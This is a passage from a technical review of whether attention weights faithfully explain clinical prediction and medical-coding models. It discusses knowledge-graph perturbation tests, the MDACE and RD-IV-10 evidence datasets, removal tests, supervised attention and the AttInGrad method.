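These scores improve on relevance alone because they come from actual predictions. But they measure whether the knowledge made the prediction more accurate, not how much the network relied on it. If a package raises the predicted chance of heart failure from 30% to 60% in a patient who never develops it, $\Delta$ is negative even though the network relied on the package. The size of the change in the prediction would measure reliance better, and it doesn't require knowing the outcome.

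Mincu and colleagues found no reliable direction for patients' sex in their kidney model, but they caution that the choice of patients or time window could explain this. The model may therefore still have used sex.

### Models that barely notice a corrupted graph

Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) ran the frozen version of the shuffling test on four non-clinical tasks in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*. Two were sets of multiple-choice questions that need everyday knowledge, and two involved recommending music and films. The models used attention over a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as "a child is found in a classroom". Developers had presented the most attended facts as explanations.

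The team trained each model on the true graph, froze it, and then corrupted the graph. One method rewired each link to an unrelated item, and another deleted all but ten links. In a third, a policy trained to preserve performance replaced the relation in each link with an implausible one. The table shows accuracy for the question sets and AUC × 100 for the recommendations, with one model for each pair of tasks.

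| Graph | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | Last.FM (music) | MovieLens (films) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True graph | 57.21 | 68.00 | 56.23 | 97.46 |
| Relations replaced by the learned policy | 55.52 | 67.70 | 56.28 | 97.25 |
| Links rewired | 52.22 | 67.00 | 53.74 | 93.42 |
| All but ten links deleted | 51.00 | 67.60 | 45.98 | 90.22 |
| Model with no graph | 53.41 | 62.00 | 50.75 | 91.30 |

On OpenBookQA, the model with the graph is six points more accurate, and once trained it keeps nearly all of this gain when almost every fact is removed. It still scored 66.40 when a vector of zeros replaced the graph's entire contribution. Most of the gain must therefore come from something other than the facts available at test time, perhaps from how training with the graph changed the rest of the model.

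On the other tasks, rewiring removed the whole gain for CommonsenseQA and much of it for both recommendation tasks, so those models did depend on which items were connected. The learned policy's results are also weaker evidence, because the policy was trained to find corruptions that would not reduce performance, much as Jain and Wallace searched for changes to attention weights that would barely affect the prediction.

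Raman and colleagues also asked three people to rate the chains of facts that received the most attention, for questions the model had answered correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, chains from the true graph averaged about 0.36 for making sense and only 0.08 to 0.11 for relevance to the question and answer. The raters agreed with one another only slightly, but these explanations were evidently not even plausible.

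Medical ontologies are more carefully built than a general graph of everyday facts, and clinical models may rely on them more. But an improvement in accuracy can't establish that, because the OpenBookQA model improved by six points and hardly relied on its facts afterward. Researchers could easily run a similar test on GRAM by giving each code the ancestors of an unrelated disease, without retraining the model, and measuring how much the predictions change.

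## How attention highlights in medical coding fare against removal tests and expert evidence

To assess the faithfulness of attention highlights in medical coding, researchers can delete the highlighted words and check whether the model still assigns the right codes. They can assess plausibility by comparing the highlights with the passages a human coder would cite. Li and colleagues ran both tests on CAML, LAAT and PLM-ICD, and attention did much better on the first than on the second. Some of that difference comes from how people mark evidence and how researchers score it.

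### How experts mark the evidence

MIMIC doesn't link codes to text, so for years researchers could only show a few highlights that looked reasonable. Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023), in *MDACE*, released the first public dataset that supplies the links. They hired two teams of two professional coders. One team coded 302 hospital stays from MIMIC-III under the rules for inpatient billing, and the other coded 52 of the same stays under the rules for billing doctors' fees. The work went as follows:

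1. A coder read the notes for a stay, including physician and radiology notes as well as the discharge summary, and assigned ICD-10 codes from scratch. MIMIC's original codes were available as a reference.
2. For each code, the coder highlighted supporting text. The inpatient team marked *sufficient* evidence, meaning enough to justify the code. The other team tried to mark *complete* evidence, meaning every supporting passage.
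3. Software translated the codes into ICD-9, so that the dataset would also suit models trained on the older system.

MDACE contains 3,934 evidence spans for inpatient billing and 5,563 for doctors' fees, averaging about two tokens each. In a trial on three charts, the coders at first agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's α (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) of 0.53 for the inpatient team and 0.24 for the doctors' fees team. Often both coders had found the same evidence in different places. After they reviewed each other's work, α rose to 0.97 and 0.96, but those figures describe a negotiated consensus. *Code Like Humans* (2025) still counts MDACE among very few public datasets of this kind for long clinical notes.

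Li and colleagues built another annotated dataset, RD-IV-10, from 150 discharge summaries in MIMIC-IV. An annotator with a medical degree read each summary alongside its recorded ICD-10 codes and highlighted every passage that supported one of them, producing 5,391 annotations. A second annotator checked some of the codes in 13 summaries.

The second annotator marked about 80% of the tokens the first chose, but the first marked only 44% of the tokens the second chose. Their agreement, measured as an F1 score out of 100, was 53.3 for tokens and 31.6 for whole spans. Since two people with medical training disagree this much about how much text counts as evidence, a score far below 100 doesn't necessarily mean that a model's highlights are bad.

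### Why a valid highlight can count as wrong

Coders usually stop once they have enough evidence, so MDACE often leaves equally good passages unmarked. Li and colleagues count an average of 13.8 evidence spans for 11.5 codes per document in MDACE, compared with 35.9 spans for 14.8 codes in RD-IV-10. In one MDACE note, the only marked evidence for long-term use of antiplatelet drugs is "plavix 75mg", but the note also lists clopidogrel, the generic name for Plavix, among the discharge medications. A model that highlighted "clopidogrel" instead would be penalized both for a false highlight and for missing the marked one.

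Cheng and colleagues reduce this problem with position-independent scores, which count a matching word or span wherever it occurs in the note. These would count a second mention of "hypertension", but not "clopidogrel" in place of "plavix". They can also count accidental matches, and Cheng and colleagues mention "hr", which may stand for "hour" in one place and "heart rate" in another.

In *The Anatomy of Evidence*, Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) examined highlights from two coding models on MDACE, made by multiplying attention weights by a gradient-based score. In about half of the cases where the model's highlights and the coders' evidence had no position in common (46% for one model and 53% for the other), the wording was the same or nearly the same. Two members of the team judged the wording without looking at the surrounding text, so they might have accepted "diabetes" from a family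 history. Even so, many highlights that seem to miss the coders' evidence may be acceptable evidence from another part of the note.

RD-IV-10's annotations cover more of the evidence, but some are doubtful. Those for long-term use of anticoagulants include aspirin, Plavix and clopidogrel, which are antiplatelet drugs with their own codes. The annotators knew medicine but, unlike the MDACE team, were not professional coders.

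The two datasets also differ in which codes a model must explain. MDACE's coders confirmed only 45% of the original inpatient codes, partly because many surgical notes were missing and perhaps because coding rules had changed. Li and colleagues tested PLM-ICD on the same hospital stays with both sets of codes. Its precision@8, the share of its eight highest-scoring codes that were right, was 78.0% against the original codes and 55.3% against MDACE's. A model tested on MDACE must often, therefore, provide evidence for codes it would not have assigned.

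RD-IV-10 keeps the original codes, but about 7% of them had no support in the summary, so no highlight can be correct for them. A common example was a history of nicotine dependence. Li and colleagues attribute the unsupported codes mostly to mistakes by the original coders, while *From Documents to Spans* (2026) points to coders' use of notes that MIMIC-IV does not include.

*From Documents to Spans* also describes MDACE as an increasingly popular benchmark for "evidence faithfulness". This use of "faithfulness" is misleading because overlap with the text that coders marked measures plausibility.

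### Keeping or deleting the most attended words

In the removal tests, Li and colleagues ran each model on only the tokens with the most attention, then on the note without them. The table gives precision@8, as a percentage, for the full set of codes. The top 200 tokens made up 11% to 17% of the text.

| Dataset | Model | Whole note | Only the top 200 tokens | Without the top 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
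| MIMIC-IV | CAML | 66.1 | 48.4 | 54.8 |
| MIMIC-IV | LAAT | 69.0 | 60.5 | 18.7 |
| MIMIC-IV | PLM-ICD | 69.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 |
| MIMIC-III | CAML | 70.8 | 45.7 | 33.0 |
| MIMIC-III | LAAT | 74.4 | 65.6 | 21.5 |
| MIMIC-III | PLM-ICD | 73.1 | 66.9 | 45.7 |

PLM-ICD did best with only 200 tokens. Li and colleagues report that it lost 10% on the 50 most common codes and 25% on all codes, but their detailed results suggest that these two figures are swapped. On all the MIMIC-IV codes, its score fell from 69.8 to 63.1, a loss of about 10%.

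The 25% figure for common codes is doubtful. It uses precision@5, which for CAML fell from 63.5 to 49.8 when the test removed only 4% of the text, while micro-F1 barely changed. The full-note figure may therefore come from a different calculation. By micro-F1, PLM-ICD lost less than 5% on the common MIMIC-IV codes, falling from 73.4 to 70.1.

The removal tests are good evidence that attention finds text the models need. LAAT scored 60.5 on MIMIC-IV when given only the 16% of the text it attended to most, and 18.7 when given only the rest. A random 16% would not have done so much better than the remainder. PLM-ICD shows the same pattern less strongly. Its score fell 33 points when the top 200 tokens were deleted, and only another 12 when the next 800 were.

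A removal test on whole notes provides less evidence about any single highlight. The 200 tokens may include many that are unnecessary for the prediction, and the average result can be good even if attention picks out the wrong text for some codes.

### Why deletion hurt PLM-ICD less than LAAT

Li and colleagues attribute PLM-ICD's smaller performance losses to its pretraining on biomedical and clinical text, which may help it extract relevant information from the remaining text. For example, it could still infer diabetes from metformin in the medication list if every mention of the disease were deleted.

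With such redundancy, as in Serrano and Smith's erasure tests, the model may have used the highlighted words even if deleting them causes only a small drop. A large drop is more informative, but deleting 200 tokens also leaves broken sentences, which could themselves contribute to the drop.

Some of PLM-ICD's advantage may come from predicting common codes regardless of what is in the note. After Li and colleagues deleted the 90% of tokens with the most attention, PLM-ICD still had a precision@8 of 21.4 on MIMIC-IV, compared with 6.4 for LAAT. Its AUC averaged over codes was 0.52, so for a typical code it was almost no better than chance at identifying which patients had it. Its AUC pooled over all codes was 0.88, which a model can achieve by ranking common codes above rare ones. LAAT's pooled AUC was only 0.54. When little of the note is left, PLM-ICD apparently predicts common codes, some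 of which will be right for many patients. This would also raise its score after the deletion of 200 tokens, even if it had relied on those tokens as much as LAAT did.

On MIMIC-IV, CAML did better without its 200 most attended tokens than with only those tokens. This is surprising because earlier experiments found attention to be a better guide in models whose encoders mix few words together, as CAML's does with its short convolutional window.

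The deletion method may be partly responsible. Each of CAML's attention weights applies to a phrase of about ten words, so keeping single tokens can break up the phrase that received the weight. Models also differ in how well they handle missing words, whichever words are removed. Deleting the same number of random tokens would help separate that tolerance from the quality of the attention weights. Keeping or deleting whole phrases would be a fairer test of CAML.

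### How closely attention matches the expert evidence

Li and colleagues then compared three kinds of evidence with the human annotations in 64 of the RD-IV-10 summaries:

- tokens with high attention in the three coding models;
- medical terms linked to SNOMED CT concepts;
- passages selected by large language models.

Precision is the share of the tokens selected by the method that the annotators also marked, and recall is the share of the annotators' tokens that the method selected. All scores below are position-independent percentages.

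| Source of evidence | Span F1 | Token F1 | Token precision | Token recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2-Flash | 24.1 | 37.3 | 26.7 | 61.9 |
| LLaMA-3.3 | 21.5 | 35.0 | 24.4 | 62.0 |
| Linked SNOMED CT terms | 9.2 | 6.1 | 8.9 | 4.7 |
| PLM-ICD attention | 0.7 | 8.8 | 4.8 | 56.4 |
| LAAT attention | 0.8 | 7.2 | 3.9 | 50.4 |
| CAML attention | 0.2 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 43.0 |

PLM-ICD's attention found 56% of the marked tokens, not far below Gemini's 62%, but its span F1 was very low because it also selected a lot of other text. Li and colleagues give the setting as 200 tokens per code, although the counts behind these scores match another of their settings, the top 10% of tokens. With exactly 200 tokens, token F1 is between 5.9 and 8.5, so the choice of setting makes little difference.

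Suppose an annotator marks "type 2 diabetes" and "DM2" as the evidence for a code, four tokens in all, and attention ranks those four above everything else in the note. Someone who looked at the top four would see perfect evidence. But if the test takes the top 200, precision is 2%, recall is 100%, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{matches}}{\text{tokens selected} + \text{tokens marked}} = \frac{2 \times 4}{200 + 4} \approx 3.9\%$$

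Span scores drop more because neighboring tokens merge into one span. If the other 196 tokens include "history" and "of" just before "type 2 diabetes", the model's span becomes "history of type 2 diabetes" and no longer matches. Each extra token can also create a false span of its own.

In the real test, PLM-ICD's attention selected 120,777 tokens across all the codes, and the annotators had marked 10,269. By the same formula, F1 could not have exceeded 15.7% even if the selection had included every marked token. The actual F1 was 8.8%, a little over half of that maximum.

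Li and colleagues also report scores that require matching tokens to be in the right position. These scores are lower for attention, but they are hard to trust. When the test counted 90% of PLM-ICD's tokens as selected, those tokens matched only 34% of the ones annotators had marked. A selection that large should have covered most of the evidence, so the positions in the two versions of the text may not have lined up.

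Cheng and colleagues chose the cut-off better. They set aside some annotated charts, found the attention weight above which highlights agreed best with the coders, and applied that threshold to new charts. Without any training on evidence, the attention of EffectiveCAN, a convolutional coding model with label-wise attention, had a position-independent F1 of 47.7 for tokens and 34.9 for spans. CAML scored 28.5 and 10.1, compared with 6.5 and 0.2 in Li and colleagues' test. The datasets differ in ways that also affect the scores, but the cut-off probably accounts for much of the gap.

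Li and colleagues' test mostly shows that 200 tokens per code is far too much to highlight, so their conclusion that the models' evidence does not align with human explanations is too strong. But setting a threshold requires some annotated notes, and even a good threshold didn't make CAML dependable. Cheng and colleagues trained it three times, and one version matched the coders far better than the others. Its span F1 averaged 10.1, with a standard deviation of 16.5. A hospital that trained CAML once could get highlights that coders find sensible or ones they would reject.

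### Terms linked through an ontology

The linked terms came from a separate collection of 272 discharge summaries, in which phrases are linked to SNOMED CT concepts. Li and colleagues used a standard mapping to convert each concept to an ICD-10 code and treated the phrase as evidence for that code, without using a coding model.

Mismatches between the two coding schemes lowered the score. In one summary, every mention of "fall" became evidence for R29.6 (repeated falls), but the recorded code was W01.0XXA (a fall on the same level from slipping, tripping or stumbling). A reader would accept "fall" as relevant to the recorded code, but the test counted the mentions as false evidence for one code and missing evidence for the other. Li and colleagues therefore believe their figures underestimate the linked terms.

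The linked terms were also short, averaging fewer than two tokens, while the annotated spans averaged five and many were long. When scored by position, the terms matched 13% of the annotated spans exactly but covered less than 5% of the annotated tokens. This helps explain why they beat attention on spans and lost to it on tokens. Attention's small lead in token F1 comes from selecting over 25 times as many tokens, at about half the precision. With exactly 200 tokens per code, CAML's attention would fall slightly behind the linked terms.

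### Evidence from a language model

Gemini 2-Flash matched the annotators best. Li and colleagues gave it the note, a code and the code's description, and asked it to copy out the passages related to the code. Software then searched for each passage in the original note, and 93% matched the text exactly or almost exactly.

Gemini's scores are impressive compared with the agreement between the two annotators. When position counted, its F1 was 21.6 for spans and 30.1 for tokens, while the annotators' was 31.6 and 53.3 on their smaller sample. Adding five annotated examples per code to the prompt raised position-independent span F1 from 63.1 to 78.2 for high blood pressure and from 76.6 to 89.5 for high cholesterol and related disorders, but only from 9.7 to 16.8 for long-term use of anticoagulants. Gemini may have disagreed with the annotators about which drugs belong under that code, and there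 were only 17 test notes.

Gemini chose these passages without access to CAML, LAAT or PLM-ICD, so it would choose the same ones whichever model had assigned the code. The linked terms don't depend on the coding model either, and neither did the text-similarity snippets that a physician once rated as highly as CAML's. All of these can show that a note supports a code, which may be what someone checking a bill wants to know, but they can't show why the model assigned it.

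A removal test could show whether PLM-ICD relies on the passages Gemini selected. Researchers could delete those passages, run PLM-ICD again, and compare the result with the effect of deleting random passages of the same length. If deleting Gemini's passages lowered the code's probability much more, PLM-ICD must have relied on at least some of that text.

### Training a coding model on that evidence

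Li and colleagues also used Gemini's passages as training data for the 50 most common codes. Their first method trained PLM-ICD to match Gemini's evidence while learning to assign codes. The second trained a named entity recognition (NER) model to find passages in a note and label each with a code. The NER model was trained on only 5,000 notes, so the fair comparison is with a PLM-ICD trained on the same notes. The evidence scores are position-independent. For the three versions of PLM-ICD, the evidence is the 50 tokens with the most attention.

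| Model | Span F1 | Token F1 | Coding macro-F1 | Coding micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 3.0 | 12.2 | 68.2 | 73.4 |
| PLM-ICD trained to match Gemini's evidence | 4.1 | 13.2 | 67.9 | 73.3 |
| PLM-ICD, 5,000 notes | 4.3 | 12.0 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| NER model, 5,000 notes | 30.6 | 27.0 | 53.5 | 67.8 |

The extra goal made PLM-ICD's highlights slightly more like the annotators' and barely affected its coding. The NER model improved the evidence far more. Its span F1 was 30.6, compared with Gemini's 23.0 on the same notes, though Gemini did better on tokens. However, the NER model's macro-F1 fell by almost eight points, which means it was worse on some of the less common codes.

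The NER model's highlights are more closely tied to its output than Gemini's highlights are to PLM-ICD's output, because the NER model marks a passage and assigns its code in the same step. The code may still depend on words outside the passage. Changing those words would test this. The retrained PLM-ICD agrees more with the annotators, but it may not rely more on the highlighted text than it did before. Repeating the removal tests on it would show whether it does.

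### Learned attention and attention guided by code descriptions

How a model calculates label-wise attention also matters. In CAML, each code's attention vector gains medical meaning only through training. A developer could instead start from the code's official description or its place in the ICD hierarchy. Metzner, Gao and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2024) compared these options in *Attention Mechanisms in Clinical Text Classification*, testing them on MIMIC-III with a convolutional encoder, two recurrent encoders and a transformer, alongside two common baseline methods.

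Pretrained descriptions and the hierarchy both helped the models assign codes. The benefit shrank with larger datasets and larger sets of codes, presumably because a model with more data can learn what the descriptions would have provided. Earlier work had mostly picked one type of attention arbitrarily, so these results are useful guidance for developers with few training notes.

Metzner and colleagues also used energy scores, the raw attention scores before the softmax, to explain differences in performance and interpretability. Energy scores avoid one weakness of attention weights, since a word's score doesn't fall just because another word's score rises. But they describe only the attention layer, and a high energy score doesn't show that the prediction would change if the word were removed.

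Descriptions may also pull attention toward text that repeats the name of a condition, while coders often rely on other evidence. When Beckh and colleagues compared the evidence in MDACE with the official descriptions, most codes had little or no overlap in wording. The exceptions included "snoring" and "pericardial effusion", where the two closely matched. For a history of nicotine dependence, 20 pieces of evidence used 19 different wordings, including "former smoker" and "the distant past". Attention guided by a description would probably find closely matching evidence easily, but might need many training examples to learn such varied wordings.

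## Whether attention can be made a better explanation

Attention weights are learned, so developers can try to train better ones. The most direct way is supervised attention, which penalizes a model during training when its weights differ from evidence that people have marked. Cheng and colleagues applied this to medical coding, using the evidence that coders marked in MDACE.

### Pulling the weights toward marked evidence

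Supervised attention needs a target for the weights. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, divide the target equally among the words that annotators marked and give every other word zero. If an annotator marked two words, each has a target of 0.5. Training then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{pred} + \lambda \, \text{KL}(A \parallel \alpha), \qquad \text{KL}(A \parallel \alpha) = \sum_t A_t \ln \frac{A_t}{\alpha_t}$$

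where $A$ is the target, $\alpha$ is the model's own set of weights, $\mathcal{L}_{pred}$ is the ordinary prediction error and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the weights match the target, and it grows as the marked words lose weight.

Suppose a cardiologist marks "furosemide" as the evidence in the three-word readmission note. Its attention weight is 0.090, so the penalty is −ln 0.090, or 2.41. Raising the word's attention score by 3, as the ontology bonus did, would increase its weight to 0.665 and cut the penalty to 0.41. But as with the bonus, the word's contribution to the output could still be 0, because the penalty depends only on the attention weights.

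A stronger penalty could bring the weight of "furosemide" close to 1, and the prediction would then have to come from the vector at that position. But with an LSTM, that vector's effect might still come from other words.

### Readers preferred weights that missed the most influential word

Zhong and colleagues tested the method on news and opinion text. Given a sentence and two things it mentions, an LSTM predicted how the first regards or affects the second. In a sentence claiming that socialized medicine will hurt Medicare, ordinary attention fell on "Medicare", while supervised attention fell on "hurt". Supervision also improved the predictions by 4.9 to 8.3 points on four versions of the task.

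To test faithfulness, the team replaced one word at a time with a placeholder and found the word whose replacement lowered the model's confidence most. They then counted how many words someone would have to check, from the highest attention weight down, before reaching that word.

On a corpus about whether one thing is good or bad for another, supervising attention greatly reduced the number of words a reader had to check. When the prediction was correct, the average fell from 8.46 words with ordinary attention to 2.02 with training on all the marked evidence, and to 2.06 with only 100 marked examples.

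The second corpus, MPQA, covers opinions reported in the news. The team showed online workers heatmaps from both models for sentences that both had classified correctly. In about 700 judgments, the workers preferred the supervised weights 34.7% of the time and the ordinary weights 18.0% of the time, with the rest draws. Yet finding the most influential word took 16.98 checks with the supervised weights, more than a random order would need. On average, 69% of the attention lay on words ranked above it, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Readers can therefore prefer weights that are a poor guide to what the model used, although these figures describe only the supervised model and so don't show whether supervision made its weights less faithful.

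Zhong and colleagues suspect that the length of the marked evidence explains the difference. Annotators marked fewer than two words on average in the first corpus and more than four in MPQA. One MPQA annotation covers "dissatisfaction over", so half of the target attention goes to "over", which the model may not need.

MDACE's short evidence spans are more like those in the first corpus, but they have another weakness as a target. The penalty discourages attention to equally good passages that coders left unmarked, even if the model relies on them.

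### Combining attention with gradients

Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024), in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, looked for a method that needs no marked evidence during training. They trained each variant of a modified PLM-ICD ten times with different random seeds and tested on 61 discharge summaries from MDACE.

They noticed that attention and gradients often disagreed about which tokens mattered, and that their failures rarely coincided. Their method, AttInGrad, multiplies the two, so a token needs support from both to score highly. The score of token *n* for code *j* is

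$$s_{j,n} = \alpha_{j,n} \left\lVert x_n \odot \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_n} \right\rVert_2$$

where $x_n$ is the token's vector before it enters the encoder, $f_j$ is the model's output for the code, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The part between the bars is the input multiplied by its gradient, the saliency measure that Bastings and Filippova describe, and the bars give the length of the resulting vector.

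One reason this helps is that attention often landed on punctuation, line breaks and other tokens with no letters or digits. Such tokens made up 32.2% of the test notes but only 5.8% of the coders' evidence. Edin and colleagues suggest that the transformer stores information about the surrounding text at these positions, where the attention layer then collects it. Training doesn't fix where the model stores this information, which could explain why the quality of the attention highlights varied so much between random seeds. The gradient traces the information back to the words it came from.

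When the team set the scores of all these tokens to zero, the F1 of attention against the coders' evidence rose from 36.5 to 40.2, and that of AttInGrad rose from 41.5 to 42.4. Removing punctuation therefore narrowed the gap between the two methods from 5.0 to 2.2 points.

The team also tried Serrano and Smith's product of each attention weight and its gradient, which accounts for how each vector pushes the prediction. It did slightly worse than attention alone, with an F1 of 34.8. This again suggests that the greater problem in this transformer is that the vectors don't correspond to the words at their positions. Attention rollout, which is meant to trace information back through the transformer by combining the attention weights of all its layers, did far worse, with an F1 of 3.1.

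The next table compares the methods. F1 measures plausibility as overlap with the coders' evidence. The team measured comprehensiveness by masking up to 100 of the highest-scoring tokens, and sufficiency by keeping only those tokens and masking the rest. Both scores are average proportional drops in the code's probability, so low sufficiency is again better. "Token masking" is a form of training explained below.

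| Training | Source of the highlights | F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Attention | 36.6 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Ordinary | Input × gradient | 31.6 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Ordinary | AttInGrad | 41.5 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| Supervised attention | Attention | 42.2 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Supervised attention | Input × gradient | 32.0 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| Supervised attention | AttInGrad | 43.0 | 0.86 | 0.34 |
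| Token masking | AttInGrad | 41.9 | 0.86 | 0.18 |

Ordinary attention did fairly well on the removal tests. Its comprehensiveness was 0.82, compared with 0.03 for random highlights, so the tokens it ranked highest mattered to the predictions. AttInGrad improved on it in all three columns and nearly matched the plausibility of supervised attention. It also left only 3.0% of codes with no highlight, compared with 21.1% for ordinary attention and 13.5% for supervised attention.

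### What supervision changed in the coding model

Supervision raised the F1 of attention highlights from 36.6 to 42.2 but that of input × gradient highlights only from 31.6 to 32.0. If the model had learned to rely more on the coders' evidence, both kinds of highlight should have matched that evidence better. Edin and colleagues conclude that supervision probably corrects a weakness of attention as an explanation method and barely changes the model's underlying logic. The coding results fit this conclusion, since micro-F1 on the test notes was 67.5 with supervision and 67.7 without it.

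With supervision, the sufficiency score for attention worsened from 0.29 to 0.42, which seems to be stronger evidence against supervision. However, the supervised model scored worse with all three kinds of highlight, so the cause may be how it reacts to heavily masked notes. Edin and colleagues themselves criticize earlier studies for using a closely related removal score to compare different models. Comparisons within one model are safer, and in both models AttInGrad had better sufficiency than attention but worse than input × gradient.

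### Limits of AttInGrad

AttInGrad's formula is a practical combination that is not derived from how the model computes its output. In the three-word note, with the attention weights held fixed, AttInGrad gives "discharged" a score of about 0.042, "alone" 0.034 and "furosemide" 0. The zero for the drug is correct, but "discharged" ranks first even though "alone" contributed more than twice as much to the prediction. In a model this simple, the gradient already includes the attention weight, so multiplying by attention counts the weight twice.

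AttInGrad scores also can't be negative, because a vector's length is never negative. So, like attention weights, they don't show whether a word counted for or against a code.

Slower methods might not have done better. LIME took about 45 minutes to explain a single note on a high-end graphics processor. On one trained model, it had an F1 of 36.1, compared with 39.9 for AttInGrad.

### Training the model to ignore irrelevant words

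Supervised attention changes the weights directly. Edin and colleagues also tried to change what the model relies on, using adversarial robustness training. This kind of training makes a model less sensitive to small changes in its input, and in image recognition it has produced more plausible explanations. They adapted three versions to clinical notes:

- *Input gradient regularization* adds the size of the gradient to the training loss, $\mathcal{L} + \lambda \lVert \nabla_X \mathcal{L} \rVert_2$, where $X$ contains the token vectors. The model has to predict well without reacting strongly to small changes in any of them.
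- *Projected gradient descent* searches for a small amount of noise that makes the model's predictions as bad as possible, then trains the model to predict correctly with the noise added.
- *Token masking* finds a mask that hides about 90% of a note while preserving the model's output as far as possible. The model then learns to give the same output for the masked note and the full one.

The three training methods had little effect on plausibility and did not change coding performance. Input gradient regularization raised the F1 of ordinary attention from 36.6 to 37.7, token masking raised it to 37.0, and projected gradient descent lowered it to 35.4. With AttInGrad, the same methods scored 41.2, 41.9 and 39.3, compared with 41.5 after ordinary training. Nearly all the improvement over previous practice therefore came from AttInGrad.

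Sufficiency did improve, from 0.22 to 0.17 with input gradient regularization and to 0.18 with token masking, though this again compares different models. The team had hoped to show that robust models use fewer words, but found no clear change in how concentrated the scores were on a few tokens. It therefore remains uncertain why the training helped.

The finding about punctuation suggests another kind of training, which keeps each vector close to the word at its position. Tutek and Šnajder's word-level objective does this for LSTMs, and Edin and colleagues think similar training might help here. They would prefer explanation methods that account for every layer, since these would not restrict the model.

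### How supervised and unsupervised highlights differ

A coder can tell little from an F1 of 42 about what the highlights look like. In July 2025, Beckh and colleagues examined them more closely, using the 50 models that Edin's team had trained (five training methods with ten random seeds each). The 61 test notes contain 586 evidence spans.

The study used all 50 models only to test whether highlight length is related to coding performance. Models were more likely to miss a code when they highlighted few words for it. The paper describes this result as counterintuitive, but it may come partly from the method. When a predicted probability is close to zero, its gradient is usually small too, so fewer tokens score above a fixed threshold. In the supervised model, codes with no highlight had an average predicted probability of 0.002.

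For the main comparison, Beckh and colleagues chose one supervised model and one trained with input gradient regularization, and explained both with AttInGrad. They sorted the highlights by how closely they matched the coders' evidence. An exact match has the same tokens as the evidence. A proximate match touches every marked passage and stays within ten tokens of it, which they consider close enough to help a coder find the evidence.

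The supervised model found at least one correct token in roughly 80% of cases. It had more exact matches and fewer complete misses than the unsupervised model. The two models had the same category of match in 74% of cases, and when only the supervised model matched exactly, the unsupervised model nearly always came close. They also recognized almost the same number of codes, 374 and 379 out of 586. Beckh and colleagues recommend collecting marked evidence only if exact highlights are important.

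The comparison probably overstates how good both models' explanations are, because the team selected the models for their explanation scores. Hospitals are more likely to choose a model for its coding performance, as Beckh and colleagues acknowledge. The "unsupervised" model still needed some marked notes to set its highlighting threshold.

Both models missed "HYPERBILIRUBINEMIA" in capital letters, which the software splits into nine pieces. The models often highlighted the same diagnosis in several places, and sometimes a drug along with the disease, such as "acyclovir" with "shingles". Beckh and colleagues doubt that a drug should count as evidence for a diagnosis, which is a fair objection from a coder's point of view. But if the model did use "acyclovir" to predict shingles, the highlight is faithful, and removing it to satisfy coders would hide a shortcut they ought to know about.

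Neither team could evaluate the highlights for wrongly predicted codes, because MDACE has no marked evidence for them. Beckh and colleagues advise researchers to at least report the number of such codes. In practice, the highlights for these codes may be the most important ones to test.

### Expert evidence from cancer reports

MDACE is too small to show what a large supply of expert evidence would do. *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used 99,125 passages that cancer data specialists had highlighted in pathology reports. Each passage, or rationale, justified the choice of the primary cancer site, the organ or tissue where the cancer began. The models had to choose among 69 sites.

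The team added each rationale to the training data as a separate short report, labeled with the cancer site, rather than penalizing the attention weights. As a control, they trained the same models on an equal number of additional full reports. The base model was a transformer for long clinical documents, and a second version added attention over words and phrases.

| Training data | Accuracy, base model | Accuracy, with phrase attention | Macro-F1, base model | Macro-F1, with phrase attention |
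|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87,252 reports | 0.885 | 0.900 | 0.567 | 0.597 |
| Plus 96,679 rationales | 0.888 | 0.904 | 0.571 | 0.617 |
| Plus 96,679 more reports | 0.903 | 0.908 | 0.611 | 0.625 |

Rationales hardly changed accuracy, and extra reports helped more on every measure. The comparison is a little unfair to rationales, because they average only 14 words and contain far less text than the same number of reports. But it is still useful for deciding how specialists should spend their time, and Metzner and colleagues recommend labeling more reports if accuracy is the goal.

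They also used 2,446 test reports to check how often the words with the most attention fell inside the specialists' rationales. The overlap was highest after training on reports plus rationales. Training on additional reports gave a similar overlap for attention to words and a lower one for attention to phrases. So rationales made the highlights slightly more plausible at best, and the team did not test whether the models relied on the highlighted words.

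Another of their experiments raises a deeper problem for supervised attention. They deleted the rationales from the training reports and trained the models on the remaining text, about 96% of the original. The base model's test accuracy was 0.881, compared with 0.885 after training on full reports, and the phrase-attention model's was 0.900 in both cases. Training on the rationales alone gave only 0.801 for the base model and 0.780 for the phrase-attention model.

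A model can learn to identify the cancer site almost as well without the passages that specialists would cite, perhaps because reports repeat the same information in other words. A model trained on full reports may still use those passages, but it can also use the rest of the text. Forcing its attention onto them could produce highlights that look convincing but mark text that is hardly necessary for the prediction.

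### Imitating the coding model with a simpler one

Developers can also look for evidence outside the attention layer. In *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021) trained a simple proxy model to imitate DR-CAML, a version of CAML that also learns from the official code descriptions. The proxy was trained on DR-CAML's predictions, not on the codes that human coders assigned. It consists of 8,922 linear regressions, one per code, that predict DR-CAML's log probability for that code from the words in the note.

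The proxy has to imitate DR-CAML on the whole dataset, unlike LIME's simple models, which each cover a single prediction. Researchers can therefore measure how well the proxy imitates DR-CAML on new notes.

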